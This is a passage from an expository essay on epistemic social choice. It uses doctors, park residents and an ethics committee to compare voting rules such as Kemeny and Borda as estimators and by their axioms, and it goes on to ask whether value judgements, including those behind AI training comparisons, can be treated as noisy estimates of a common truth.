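The result holds for every p above one half, so the hospital can find the most likely ranking without knowing how accurate its doctors are, as long as they are equally accurate and better than chance. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with the underlying rule.

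One of Condorcet's examples shows how the rule treats cycles. Young supposes that its 60 voters are comparing three ways to reduce crime: hiring police (a), lengthening prison sentences (b) and training ex-convicts (c). The correct ranking orders them by how much crime each prevents per dollar. The voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. The most likely ranking is b, c, a, which agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise judgements. The next most likely is a, b, c, which agrees with 100.

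A cycle is a problem for the axiomatic approach because each majority seems entitled to have its preference followed. Here at least one majority must be mistaken, because a ranking of policies by how well they prevent crime cannot contain a cycle. The estimated ranking goes against the narrowest majority, 33 to 27, because this explains the votes with the fewest individual errors.

### The most likely ranking and the most likely winner

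Condorcet also argued that an alternative which beats every other by a majority is the one most likely to be best. Young (1988) points out that this is not always true, and the five doctors are a counterexample. Three of them rank the treatments a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so a is the Condorcet winner. Adding up the weights f^D of the rankings that put a treatment first gives the probability that it is best.

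| Best treatment | Rankings that put it first, with their disagreements | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c (4) and a, c, b (9) | f⁴ + f⁹ |
| b | b, a, c (5) and b, c, a (6) | f⁵ + f⁶ |
| c | c, a, b (10) and c, b, a (11) | f¹⁰ + f¹¹ |

The weights for a and b are equal when f is about 0.682, which corresponds to p of about 0.594, hence the 59% threshold in the doctors example.

When doctors are reliable, f is small and its higher powers are negligible, so only f⁴ and f⁵ matter, and the treatment at the top of the most likely ranking wins. When doctors are barely better than chance, f is just below 1 and can be written as 1 − e, where e is small. Then f^D is approximately 1 − De, and the weights are about 2 − 13e for a, 2 − 11e for b and 2 − 21e for c. Every ranking is almost as likely as any other, and the treatment most likely to be best is b, whose two rankings have the fewest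 disagreements in total.

That treatment is always the Borda winner. The two rankings that put a first differ only in the order of b and c, so each of the five doctors disagrees with exactly one of them about that pair. This adds five disagreements to a's total, and b and c each get five in the same way. The rest of a treatment's total depends on how often doctors rank another treatment above it, and each such case counts twice because it conflicts with both rankings. This happens four times for a, three times for b and eight times for c, so the totals are 13, 11 and 21. The treatment that doctors rank below others least often therefore has the lowest total, and it also has the highest Borda score.

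The amount of noise needed for Borda to be right depends on the number of voters. If 500 doctors split in the same proportions as the five, the threshold falls from 59% to about 50.1%. The members of a large group can each be very unreliable and still together provide enough evidence for the Condorcet winner. The two answers therefore differ mainly for small groups of poor judges. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* justifies its focus on noisy cases by arguing that nearly any sensible method works when noise is low. In its experiments, the methods that are optimal under high noise also beat other methods at more realistic noise levels.

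That work began with EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players design RNA molecules that should fold into stable shapes. Biochemists can synthesise only a few designs each week, and they need only one good one. The players' votes should therefore produce a shortlist that is likely to include the best design, even if the rest are poor. When the votes are very noisy, the best shortlist consists of the designs with the highest Borda scores. Taking the first few designs from the most likely ranking did badly in the experiments. If the aim is instead to identify the top k designs in the right order, the best rule for very noisy votes is Borda when k is one and Kemeny when k includes every design, with other rules in between.

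### Errors that voters share

So far we have assumed that voters err independently. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent. If all the doctors have read the same misleading trial report, they will tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, lists other influences that can make voters err together, such as shared concepts and methods, or a hot and noisy room.

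One response is to assume independence only among doctors who face the same evidence. Once we know what was in the report, learning that one doctor is wrong may not change how likely another is to be wrong. But the jury theorem then requires that doctors be right more often than wrong even when the report is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a tension between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if we hold the common causes fixed, but then there are some cases in which most people are wrong.

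The following table gives the probability that a majority is right in three imaginary hospitals. In the first, errors are independent. In the second, each doctor is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. In the third, everyone is right on 40% of the questions, and each doctor is right 40% of the time on the rest.

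| Hospital | One doctor | 5 doctors | 101 doctors | 10,001 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 68% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Evidence misleads on a quarter of questions | 60% | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Evidence misleads on most questions | 64% | 59% | 41% | 40% |

The first two hospitals are almost equally accurate with one doctor or five. With 101 doctors, the second is close to its ceiling of 75% accuracy, because its majority is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it misleads. In the third hospital, the average doctor is still right more often than wrong, but asking more doctors makes the majority less likely to be right.

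Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the jury theorem's assumption about accuracy with a weaker one that the second hospital meets and the third does not. Voters' accuracy must be, say, 20 points above one half at least as often as it is 20 points below, and the same must hold for every other distance from one half. Larger groups are then more reliable, but their reliability need not approach certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann find the original theorem's conclusion that large groups are nearly infallible so implausible that theorems which reach it might count as "arguments against their own premises".

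More voters can still help if they make different errors. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that, under some conditions, majority rule, Kemeny and Borda all find the truth in a large electorate even if many voters' errors are correlated. The main conditions are that the votes point to the truth on average, and that the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Covariance measures how far two voters tend to err together. Adding voters reduces the part of the variance in the share of correct votes that comes from each voter's own randomness, but not necessarily the part that comes from the average covariance between pairs of voters.

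Suppose that doctors in the same hospital share a teacher and therefore make similar mistakes, while doctors in different hospitals make mistakes independently. If 100 hospitals each send ten doctors to a survey, fewer than 1% of all pairs share a teacher, and the correlation does little harm. If one hospital sends all 1,000 doctors, every pair shares a teacher, and the survey may contain little more information than the teacher's own opinion. Pivato cites a similar earlier result by Dietrich and Christian List, which shows that if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, no electorate can be more reliable than those sources.

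Discussion also creates correlation, but Pivato finds that a large group can still reach the truth if no individual has too much influence and the network of people who influence each other is not too densely connected.

### An unknown noise model

The Kemeny estimate can be computed without knowing p, but it assumes the rest of the Mallows model. Suppose 5,000 doctors rank three treatments. 60% of them rank the treatments a, b, c, which is the true ranking, and 40% rank them b, c, a because they learned from a textbook that underrates a. Kemeny and Copeland return the true ranking. Borda puts b first, and would still do so with five million doctors split the same way, although under the Mallows model it also recovers the true ranking when the electorate is large enough.

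If the true ranking were instead b, a, c, Borda would be right on the same ballots, however many there were in these proportions. Kemeny and Copeland would be wrong, because 60% of doctors would have put a and b in the wrong order. The hospital cannot find out which ranking is true by collecting more ballots in the same proportions.

The hospital can tell from the ballots that the Mallows model is false. Under that model, if the true ranking were a, b, c, more doctors would submit b, a, c, which contains one mistake, than b, c, a, which contains two. Since none of the 5,000 ballots is b, a, c, the hospital can be confident that something other than independent error affected them. It has to learn about the textbook from some other source.

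One approach is to look for rules that need less information about the noise. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* describes work by Ioannis Caragiannis, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah on rules that recover the truth under a whole family of noise models. In a simple case, suppose voters err independently and each is more likely than not, by some minimum margin, to order any given pair correctly. Then in a large enough electorate every pairwise majority is right, and Kemeny and Copeland both return the true ranking, whatever the noise's other properties.

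A still weaker assumption is that the true ranking is more common among the ballots than any other ranking. Choosing the most common ballot then finds the true ranking if there are enough voters, but the number needed can be very large. Ten alternatives have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, so even a large electorate might not contain two identical ballots.

Small departures from the assumed model are less serious. Pivato shows that the Kemeny rule still finds the truth in a large electorate if each voter's actual error probabilities are close enough to those in the model, even if those probabilities differ from voter to voter. But Conitzer and Sandholm show that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. The existence of such a model is therefore not a reason to prefer a rule unless there is some evidence for the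 model.

### Voters who do not report what they think

Even voters who all want the right answer can have a reason to misreport their opinions. Suppose that twelve jurors must all vote to convict for a conviction, that each is right 60% of the time, and that guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. One juror privately leans towards innocence. A vote to acquit changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are reporting honestly, there are eleven opinions for guilt and one for innocence, which makes guilt about 58 times more likely than innocence, so the juror should vote to convict. But if every juror reasons this way, they all vote to convict regardless of what they think, and the verdict provides no information about guilt.

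Pivato draws on a theorem by the economist Andrew McLennan that limits this problem. When everyone wants the group to be right, no individual voter has a reason to depart from a combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance. The theorem does not make unanimity a good rule or ensure that voters will find the best combination.

Voters who want a wrong answer are harder to deal with. One ballot can sometimes change a maximum likelihood estimate drastically. If one doctor in the group of five switches from a, b, c to b, c, a, the Kemeny ranking becomes b, c, a, and treatment a falls from first place to last. A single voter has less influence in a large electorate, but a coalition may still have a lot.

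*Robust Voting Rules* assumes that honest ballots follow the Mallows model and that colluders see all of them before choosing their own. It describes a rule that tolerates collusion by up to 10% of voters. To measure error, it squares the number of places each alternative is from its true position, adds the squares and takes the square root. If a share s of the voters collude, their effect on this error is at most a constant times s log(1/s)/(1 − f), where f approaches 1 as honest voters become less reliable. The bound therefore grows as reliability falls, but it does not grow with the number of alternatives. Because the constant is unspecified, we cannot use the bound to calculate how many places a particular coalition could move a particular treatment.

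Adding honest voters reduces both the error from ordinary noise and the influence of a fixed number of colluders. Ten colluders matter much less among a million voters than among a hundred. But if colluders remain 5% of the electorate as it grows, no rule can eliminate their influence completely, because a coalition of that size can make ballots generated by one true ranking look like ballots generated by a slightly different one.

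## Can one rule satisfy both approaches?

The Kemeny rule returns the most likely ranking when voters err as the Mallows model assumes. It also has an axiomatic justification. In *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, Young and Levenglick (1977) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. Anyone who accepts all three therefore has to use it, whether or not the voters are estimating a correct ranking.

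### Three axioms and one rule

The axioms concern rules that return a full ranking, or several rankings if they tie.

- *Neutrality*, as in May's theorem: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- *Reinforcement*: suppose two separate electorates rank the same alternatives, and at least one ranking is a result in both. Then the combined electorate returns exactly the rankings that the two results have in common.
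- *The Condorcet condition*: if a majority prefers x to y, no returned ranking places y directly above x. If x and y tie and a returned ranking has them next to each other, swapping them gives another returned ranking.

Kemeny is neutral because it only counts disagreements, and the count does not depend on what the alternatives are called. It also meets the Condorcet condition. If a ranking placed two neighbours against the majority, swapping them would reduce the disagreements without affecting any other pair, so Kemeny would not have returned that ranking. On the five residents' ballots, the condition allows only the ranking a, b, c, so Borda's ranking b, a, c fails it.

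We can check reinforcement by splitting the residents into a group of three (two who rank a, b, c and one who ranks b, c, a) and a group of two (one with each ranking).

| Ranking | Disagreements in the group of three | In the group of two | Among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| b, c, a | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| a, c, b | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| c, a, b | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 4 | 11 |

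The rule returns the ranking a, b, c for the group of three, and three tied rankings, including a, b, c, for the group of two. The groups share only a, b, c, and the rule returns that ranking alone for all five voters. Whenever two groups share at least one ranking, the rule returns exactly the shared rankings for the combined group, because a ranking's total disagreements are the sum of its disagreements with each group. A ranking with the fewest disagreements in both groups therefore has the fewest in total, and another ranking can match that total only by matching it in each group.

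The proof that no other rule qualifies starts by showing that only the majority margins matter. Suppose two electorates, North and South, have the same margin on every pair, and a third, Mirror, has the opposite margins. Combining Mirror with either North or South leaves every pair tied, so by the Condorcet condition all rankings tie. By reinforcement, adding a group of voters for whom all rankings tie doesn't change the result. North, South and Mirror together therefore give the same result as North alone and as South alone, so North and South must give the same result.

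The rest of the proof is geometric. Reinforcement implies that if two sets of margins lead to the same ranking, any weighted average of them does too. Flat boundaries must therefore separate the margins that lead to one ranking from those that lead to another. Neutrality and the Condorcet condition force each boundary to lie where the two rankings disagree with the voters equally often.

Kemeny left open which of two rules to use. One minimises the total number of disagreements, as a median minimises total distance. The other squares each voter's number of disagreements and minimises the sum, as a mean does with distances. On the five ballots, the squares add up to 8 for a, b, c and 5 for b, a, c, so the second rule gives Borda's ranking. That ranking differs from every resident's ballot on one pair, whereas a, b, c matches three residents' ballots exactly and differs from the other two on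 two pairs each. Young and Levenglick chose the median because it meets the Condorcet condition. Someone who cared more about spreading disappointment evenly might choose the mean.

### When the result is only a winner

Young and Levenglick also proved that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner satisfies reinforcement for winners when there are three or more alternatives. An example with nine ballots shows why.

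Six residents live north of the park, and their ballots form a cycle: two rank a, b, c; two rank b, c, a; and two rank c, a, b. Any rule has to name at least one winner here. Suppose it names a (the same argument works for b or c with the letters changed). Of the three residents to the south, two rank a, c, b and one ranks c, a, b, so a is the Condorcet winner there. Reinforcement requires a to win when both sides vote together. But among all nine residents, c beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so c is the Condorcet winner.

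When Kemeny is used to choose rankings, it avoids the contradiction. The north returns a tie between the three rankings in the cycle, and the south returns a, c, b, which is not one of them. Because the two results share no ranking, reinforcement does not constrain the combined result, which is c, a, b. When Kemeny is used to choose only winners, it violates reinforcement. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) lists this conflict among the main objections to requiring a rule to choose the Condorcet winner.

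Some rules do satisfy reinforcement for winners. Among rules that treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally, the ones that satisfy it are exactly the *scoring rules*, such as Borda. A scoring rule gives an alternative a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot, and may use a second set of points to break ties.

### Which common rules are estimators?

Condorcet started with a noise model and derived a rule. Conitzer and Sandholm instead started with rules that people already use and asked whether each one is the maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. They required the noise model to be the same for all voters, with each voter erring independently.

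Their main tool for ruling rules out is short. Let V₁ and V₂ be the ballots of two electorates, and let s be a possible truth. Because voters err independently,

P(V₁ and V₂ | s) = P(V₁ | s) × P(V₂ | s).

When votes are independent, the likelihood of two electorates' combined votes is the product of the likelihoods for each electorate. If a result s maximizes both likelihoods, it also maximizes their product, and another result can tie with s only if it ties in both electorates. So a rule that returns the same result in two electorates but a different one when they vote together cannot be a maximum likelihood estimator for independent votes.

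This is reinforcement again. In the axiomatic approach, people may accept or reject it as a requirement, but when votes are independent, it follows from multiplying probabilities. The nine ballots therefore show that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can be an estimator of the winner in this sense.

| Rule | How it works | Estimator of the winner? | Estimator of the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
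| Scoring rules, such as Borda and plurality | Fixed points for each position on a ballot | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | Eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, transfers its ballots and repeats | No | Yes, with a qualification |
| Bucklin | Counts first places, then first and second places, and so on, until an alternative appears on more than half the ballots | No | No |
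| Copeland | Counts pairwise wins | No | No |
| Maximin | Scores each alternative by its worst pairwise result | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | No | No |

STV shows that the answer can depend on what the rule estimates. In one electorate, three voters rank c, a, b, four rank a, b, c and six rank b, a, c. STV eliminates c, whose three votes go to a, and a wins by 7 to 6. A second electorate has the same ballots with b and c exchanged, so a wins there too. When the two electorates are combined, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so STV eliminates a first. This counts against STV as an estimator of the winner, but not as an estimator of rankings, because STV ranks b second in one electorate and c second in the other.

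The qualification in the table concerns the noise model behind STV, which requires some errors to be so much rarer than others that no number of the more common errors outweighs a single rare one. Fixed probabilities can ensure this only up to a certain number of voters. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, 2009) later clarified how far STV counts as an estimator.

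Every rule meets the statistical requirement if votes may be dependent. For each possible truth, the noise model can give positive probability to every profile on which the rule returns that truth and zero probability to all others. The rule is then always right under that model. The same construction works for a rule that elects the alternative with the most last-place votes.

### Two noise models for the same doctors

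The test is harder to pass when errors are independent, but a rule can still pass it because of an odd noise model. In Conitzer and Sandholm's model for scoring rules, a ballot's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the best alternative. Multiplying these probabilities across ballots gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to that alternative's total points, so the alternative with the most points is the most likely to be best.

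For plurality, this means a doctor who fails to rank the best of three treatments first is as likely to rank it last as second. It is hard to see why doctors would err like that. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their noise models are. They think one use of knowing a rule's noise model is that people can question the model and change the rule if the model looks wrong.

Borda's noise model looks more sensible. Under it, a doctor ranks the best of three treatments first 57% of the time, second 29% and last 14%. The Mallows model gives the same three figures if doctors order two thirds of neighbouring pairs correctly. Yet given the five doctors' ballots, the treatment most likely to be best is *b* under Borda's model, with a probability of 65%, and *a* under the Mallows model, with 57%.

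The Mallows model assumes that the inferior treatments have a true order, while Borda's model does not. All five doctors rank b above c, as one would expect under the Mallows model if the true order were a, b, c. To distinguish the models, the hospital would need to know how doctors have ordered the inferior treatments in the past, not just how often they picked the best one.

### Designing an estimator and then checking the axioms

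In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) propose using statistics to design voting rules and axioms to evaluate them. In their example, friends choosing a restaurant want both a good restaurant and a decent voting rule. The designer picks a noise model, a list of possible decisions and a *loss function*, which measures how bad each decision is for each possible truth. The rule then returns the decision with the lowest expected loss.

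They study the loss function that a hospital with room for one treatment would use. The loss is zero if the chosen alternative is truly the best, and one otherwise. They apply it to the Mallows model and to a variant in which the truth itself may contain a cycle, as it might among tactics in a game. Both resulting rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and *monotonicity*, which requires that moving a winner up on some ballots never makes it lose. Neither rule always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, and both can even reject an alternative that more than half the voters rank first. In the example of the five doctors, the Mallows version does this whenever the doctors order fewer than about 59% of pairs correctly.

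Both rules also fail reinforcement, which may be surprising in rules built from independent votes. Suppose two wards each have five doctors who vote as in the example and order 58% of neighbouring pairs correctly. Each ward on its own should choose b, which has a 46% probability of being the best treatment, against 44% for a. If the wards pool their ten ballots, a leads by 56% to 43%.

Both calculations are correct. The doctors' errors are independent given the full true ranking. If we know only which treatment is best, their ballots are still correlated, because they all depend on the true order of the other treatments. The multiplication that guarantees reinforcement is therefore valid for full rankings but not for winners. A hospital that wants to cure patients has no reason to regret violating reinforcement here, because the axiom, though it seems to express simple coherence, would require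 the hospital to choose the treatment that is less likely to be best.

The version that allows a cyclic truth is quick to compute, but the Mallows version and Kemeny are both NP-hard, so no known method computes them quickly in all cases with many alternatives. If votes follow the Mallows model, all three rules almost always select the same winner in a large electorate, so the choice between them matters mostly when the group is small or the model is wrong.

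Berker and colleagues combine the approaches in a different way. A designer can first restrict the candidate rules to those that satisfy chosen axioms. Their method then picks the rule whose results agree most across random halves of the voters, without assuming a ground truth. When the researchers generated ballots from known noise models, the method picked the maximum likelihood estimator where it could. But a rule's results can agree across halves and still be wrong. In the hospital where 40% of 5,000 doctors had learned from a misleading textbook, Kemeny would return one ranking in nearly every half and Borda would return another, so both would look almost perfectly consistent even though at least one is wrong.

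### Scores fitted to comparisons

Many systems collect comparisons between two alternatives instead of the rankings considered so far. They then fit a *random utility model*, which gives each alternative a score, adds random noise to it each time someone judges the alternative, and assumes that the person picks the alternative with the higher noisy score. Examples include the Bradley-Terry model and the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses normally distributed noise. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia asked which axioms such a model satisfies when each alternative can have any score and the scores are chosen to maximise the likelihood of the comparisons.

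Noothigattu and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting one rule to satisfy both approaches. In one project, researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled the answers, fitted a single Bradley-Terry model and used the scores to help an algorithm prioritise patients. Random utility models such as Bradley-Terry describe one person whose perception of the scores is unsteady. Pooling the answers treats a crowd as that one person, which Noothigattu and colleagues call a "leap of faith". If the statistical assumption is wrong, axioms can still guarantee that the result is not absurd.

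Two axioms hold under mild conditions on the noise:

- *Pareto optimality*, in a version for comparisons. Suppose a beats b more often than it loses to b, and does better than b against every other alternative, with more wins and fewer losses. Then a never scores lower than b. The proof is simple: if a did score lower, exchanging the two scores would make the data more probable.
- *Monotonicity*, in a strong form. One more comparison in which a beats b never reduces a's lead over any alternative, and never improves b's position relative to any. This took much more work to prove, because a new comparison can shift all the scores at once.

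Noothigattu and colleagues show that pairwise majority consistency fails, using data in which a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. It also fails on the five residents' ballots, where the pitch beats both the garden and the dog run by 3 to 2, and the garden beats the dog run by 5 to 0. The most likely Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for the pitch, 0.31 for the garden and −1.24 for the dog run, so the garden comes first. Matching both of the pitch's 3 to 2 wins would require equal scores for the garden and the dog run, but the garden's 5 to 0 win rules that out. The fitted scores are a compromise, and they imply a 58% chance that a resident prefers the garden to the pitch, when only 40% of them do.

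Noothigattu and colleagues drew random vote shares for three alternatives, always with majority preferences that formed a ranking. Bradley-Terry departed from that ranking in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone-Mosteller in 17.8%. Real comparisons are not spread evenly over the possibilities, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

*Separability* fails too. It requires that if *a* scores above *c* in each of two datasets, it also does so when they are combined. Suppose *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4 in both datasets, *c* beats *b* by 100 to 1 in the first, and *b* beats *a* by 100 to 1 in the second. Each dataset alone puts *a* above *c*, but the combined data strongly support the ranking *c*, *b*, *a*, and the fitted scores give that order. Kemeny would do the same. Reinforcement doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when two electorates share the whole result, not just the order of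 one pair. Noothigattu and colleagues reasonably consider the model's behaviour here sensible.

The guarantee of Pareto optimality depends on the model being able to give each alternative any score. Ge and colleagues show that it can fail when scores must be a linear function of the alternatives' features.

### Is an estimator a justified rule?

A proof that a rule is an estimator under some noise model shows only that the rule's answer is the most likely one if voters err as the model describes. Past cases can provide evidence that the doctors err this way, but there can be no such evidence for the residents, because they are not estimating anything.

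Kemeny's rule can be justified without the condition. In *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko compare the statistical justification of rules with one based on distance, in which a rule finds the nearest profile where the voters agree. For Kemeny, distance is the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed on the ballots. The residents are four swaps away from all ranking a, b, c, and further from agreeing on any other ranking. The ranking a, b, c is therefore a compromise in a clear sense, and this justification doesn't assume that any voter is mistaken.

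A good estimator can also be unfair. Suppose a statistician wants to give more weight to more accurate voters, and estimates each voter's accuracy from how often they agree with the collective ranking. This may be sensible in a hospital, but in the park, the two garden supporters agree with the ranking a, b, c on only one pair out of three. The formula for weighting voters by accuracy would give them negative weights, so their support for a garden would count against it.

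Kemeny with equal votes has a milder version of the same problem. If the town has ten small parks, and the same three residents outvote the same two in each, Kemeny gives the three their first choice all ten times. With doctors, that would be right, because the majority is the better guide every time. But the two residents might reasonably expect to get their way in about four of the parks. Neutrality, reinforcement and the Condorcet condition do not require this, because none of them involves comparing one decision with another.

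## Could value judgements be estimates of a common truth?

The five doctors were trying to report a fact, and the five residents were saying what they would enjoy. Many votes fit neither description. Suppose five members of a hospital ethics committee rank three patients for one donated kidney. They agree on every medical fact, and none stands to gain from the result. Three put patient a first because a is the youngest, and two put patient b first because b has waited longest. Each member is giving an opinion about what is right and can sensibly wonder whether that opinion is mistaken, although no clinical trial could settle the question.

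### Interests and judgements

In 1977, Sen criticised social choice theorists for using a single framework to combine both people's interests and their judgements. Dividing a cake is a simple case of combining interests. If three people each want as much cake as possible, under any division two of them would gain by voting to take part of the third's slice. They would vote the same way whether the third person was well fed or starving. To judge the division, we need to compare how much each person gains or loses. Arrow's framework leaves that comparison out, so Sen considered it inadequate for combining interests.

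The ethics committee combines judgements, so how much each member would mind losing the vote seems irrelevant to who should get the kidney. The two cases also differ in who should have a say. A stranger who has thought hard about transplants may have an opinion the committee ought to hear, whereas strangers have no claim to the cake.

Sen distinguishes voters' interests from their judgements, but this leaves open whether there is a truth behind what they express. The doctors and the committee members both submit judgements, but only the doctors have an undisputed ground truth. In AI training, a comparison can express an interest or a judgement, since annotators may pick the response they would enjoy reading or the one they think a chatbot ought to give.

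### Votes as evidence of the common good

Some political theorists think that ordinary political votes resemble the doctors' ballots more than they appear to. They usually start from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote in 1762 that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it accords with the general will, which aims at the common good. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, find three assumptions in his theory: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and when they sincerely try to identify it, the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it. They argue that Condorcet's model of voting shares all three.

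Rousseau also claimed that citizens in the minority were mistaken about the general will. Condorcet's jury theorem would make this almost certain in a large electorate of competent, independent voters. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* rejects that interpretation because Rousseau took the majority's opinion to constitute the general will, not just to be strong evidence of it. Joshua Cohen, whose conditions for treating votes as estimates include an independent standard of correctness, thought instead that reasonable followers of Rousseau regard majority judgement as an "imperfect procedure" for identifying the general will, according to Schwartzberg (2015) in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*. Whichever reading is right, votes can be evidence of the general will only if they do not themselves determine it.

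List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, use this point to separate two camps. Epistemic democrats believe that some outcome is correct whatever procedure people use, and want the rule that finds it most often. Procedural democrats deny that any outcome is correct independently of the procedure that produced it. Both camps favour majority rule for two alternatives, but they can disagree when there are more.

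Condorcet's theorem covers only two alternatives, but List and Goodin extend it to plurality rule with any number of them. Voters can then be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct alternative than any particular wrong one. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct alternative, and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the two wrong ones. The correct alternative wins outright about 61% of the time with 51 voters, and over 96% of the time with 1,001. But if the correct alternative were the one with the 35% chance, a wrong one would win over 96% of the time with 1,001 voters.

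List and Goodin also find that the familiar rules are about equally good at finding the truth once there are more than about 50 voters. If so, a group could choose its rule for its fairness and lose little accuracy. But a group can rely on this only if voters' errors are independent. In the example of the doctors with the misleading textbook, the Kemeny and Borda rules gave different answers however many doctors voted.

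David Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* raises a different difficulty. If political questions have correct answers, some people are probably better than others at finding them, which may seem to be a reason for letting those people rule. Estlund still thinks that democracy's value depends partly on how well it finds good answers. If fairness were all that mattered, he has argued, a coin toss would do as well as an election. Proceduralists can reply that a fair procedure has to respond to what people want, which a coin toss does not. That is a good reply for the residents, who want different parks, but it is less convincing for the ethics committee, whose members want nothing for themselves. The hospital presumably consults them instead of tossing a coin because it thinks their opinions are some guide to what it should do.

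### What moral realism would add

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, there may be a fact about who should get the kidney. This would provide the ground truth that the statistical approach needs, but votes would be evidence of it only if voters were better than chance and their errors were sufficiently independent.

A hospital can check its doctors' competence by comparing their past rankings with later trials, but competence on moral questions is hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct answers. Robert Goodin and David Estlund point out that, without one, a 60 to 40 split in a large electorate could come from voters who are right 60% of the time on average or from voters who are right 40% of the time.

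Large majorities have accepted slavery in some societies and condemned it in others. If there is one truth about slavery, many of these majorities were wrong. Large groups of competent, independent voters would almost never be wrong, so a realist has to conclude that people sometimes fail at least one of the theorem's conditions, even on questions this serious.

A realist might answer that education and argument have improved people's moral judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that education and deliberation seem inessential in Condorcet's theorem, but matter in a jury theorem where large crowds stay fallible.

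Shared culture threatens the independence of people's value judgements. Moral outlooks tend to come in a few very large clusters, unlike the many separate hospitals in which shared errors did little harm. Suppose everyone on Earth belongs to one of five equally large moral traditions and follows it faithfully, and each tradition is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A vote of all humanity would then be right about 68% of the time, the same as a vote of five people, one from each tradition. Recruiting annotators from more countries would help only to the extent that it added outlooks that make different errors.

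Some errors might be common to every tradition. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true, so we have little reason to trust them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines what such arguments imply for the main technical approaches to aligning AI. If the arguments succeed, adding more human voters cannot correct the bias, because they all inherited it. The arguments are disputed, and a realist can reply that evolution also gave us the ability to reason about our attitudes and revise them.

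Self-interest can push voters' competence below chance on the questions where a minority most needs protection. Suppose an unjust policy benefits 70% of voters, each of whom has only a 30% chance of recognising its injustice. The policy harms the remaining voters, who each have a 90% chance of recognising the injustice. The average voter then has a 48% chance of being right, and a large electorate will almost certainly approve the policy.

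One remedy is to hide from people how a decision will affect them. Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies the idea to choosing principles for AI. The paper presents the veil as a way to make the choice fair, but a realist could also value it for removing a source of error. The veil does much less to correct for the influence of shared culture, because people behind it keep the moral outlook they grew up with.

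### Mistakes without moral facts

*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes, but they can still recognise at least three kinds of mistake that members of the ethics committee might make.

One kind of error is relying on a false factual belief. Suppose the files gave a's age as 25 when a is 52. Once they learn this, two of a's three supporters switch to b, and a 3 to 2 majority for a becomes 4 to 1 for b. The two had meant to favour youth, so their first ballots were wrong by their own standards. Another is inconsistency. A member might prefer a when the report gives each patient's chance of survival, and b when it presents the same information as chances of death. The third is a judgement that the member would withdraw after reflection, perhaps on realising that it came from tiredness or prejudice.

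The DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) lists similar problems with the preferences people reveal through their choices, which can be irrational or based on false information. He adds that preferences can be malicious, and that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. These last two problems are harder for an anti-realist to deal with. A well-informed, consistent and reflective person can still want to hurt others. The anti-realist can oppose that person, but cannot treat the preference as a noisy report of a kinder one.

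Lowered hopes are difficult for a different reason. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish between people who learn something about the world or themselves and people whose values really change, through drift, by choice or in response to oppressive surroundings. Learning makes preferences better informed, but after a real change of values there may be no sense in which either the old or the new preferences are more accurate. Someone who wants to correct the preferences therefore first has to decide which changes are legitimate.

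An anti-realist can therefore use statistics to estimate what each person would think after correcting their own mistakes. But for a committee of five, this means estimating five considered rankings, and averaging across members makes sense only if those rankings are the same. If they differ, the hospital could estimate each member's considered ranking separately and then combine the five with a rule chosen for its fairness.

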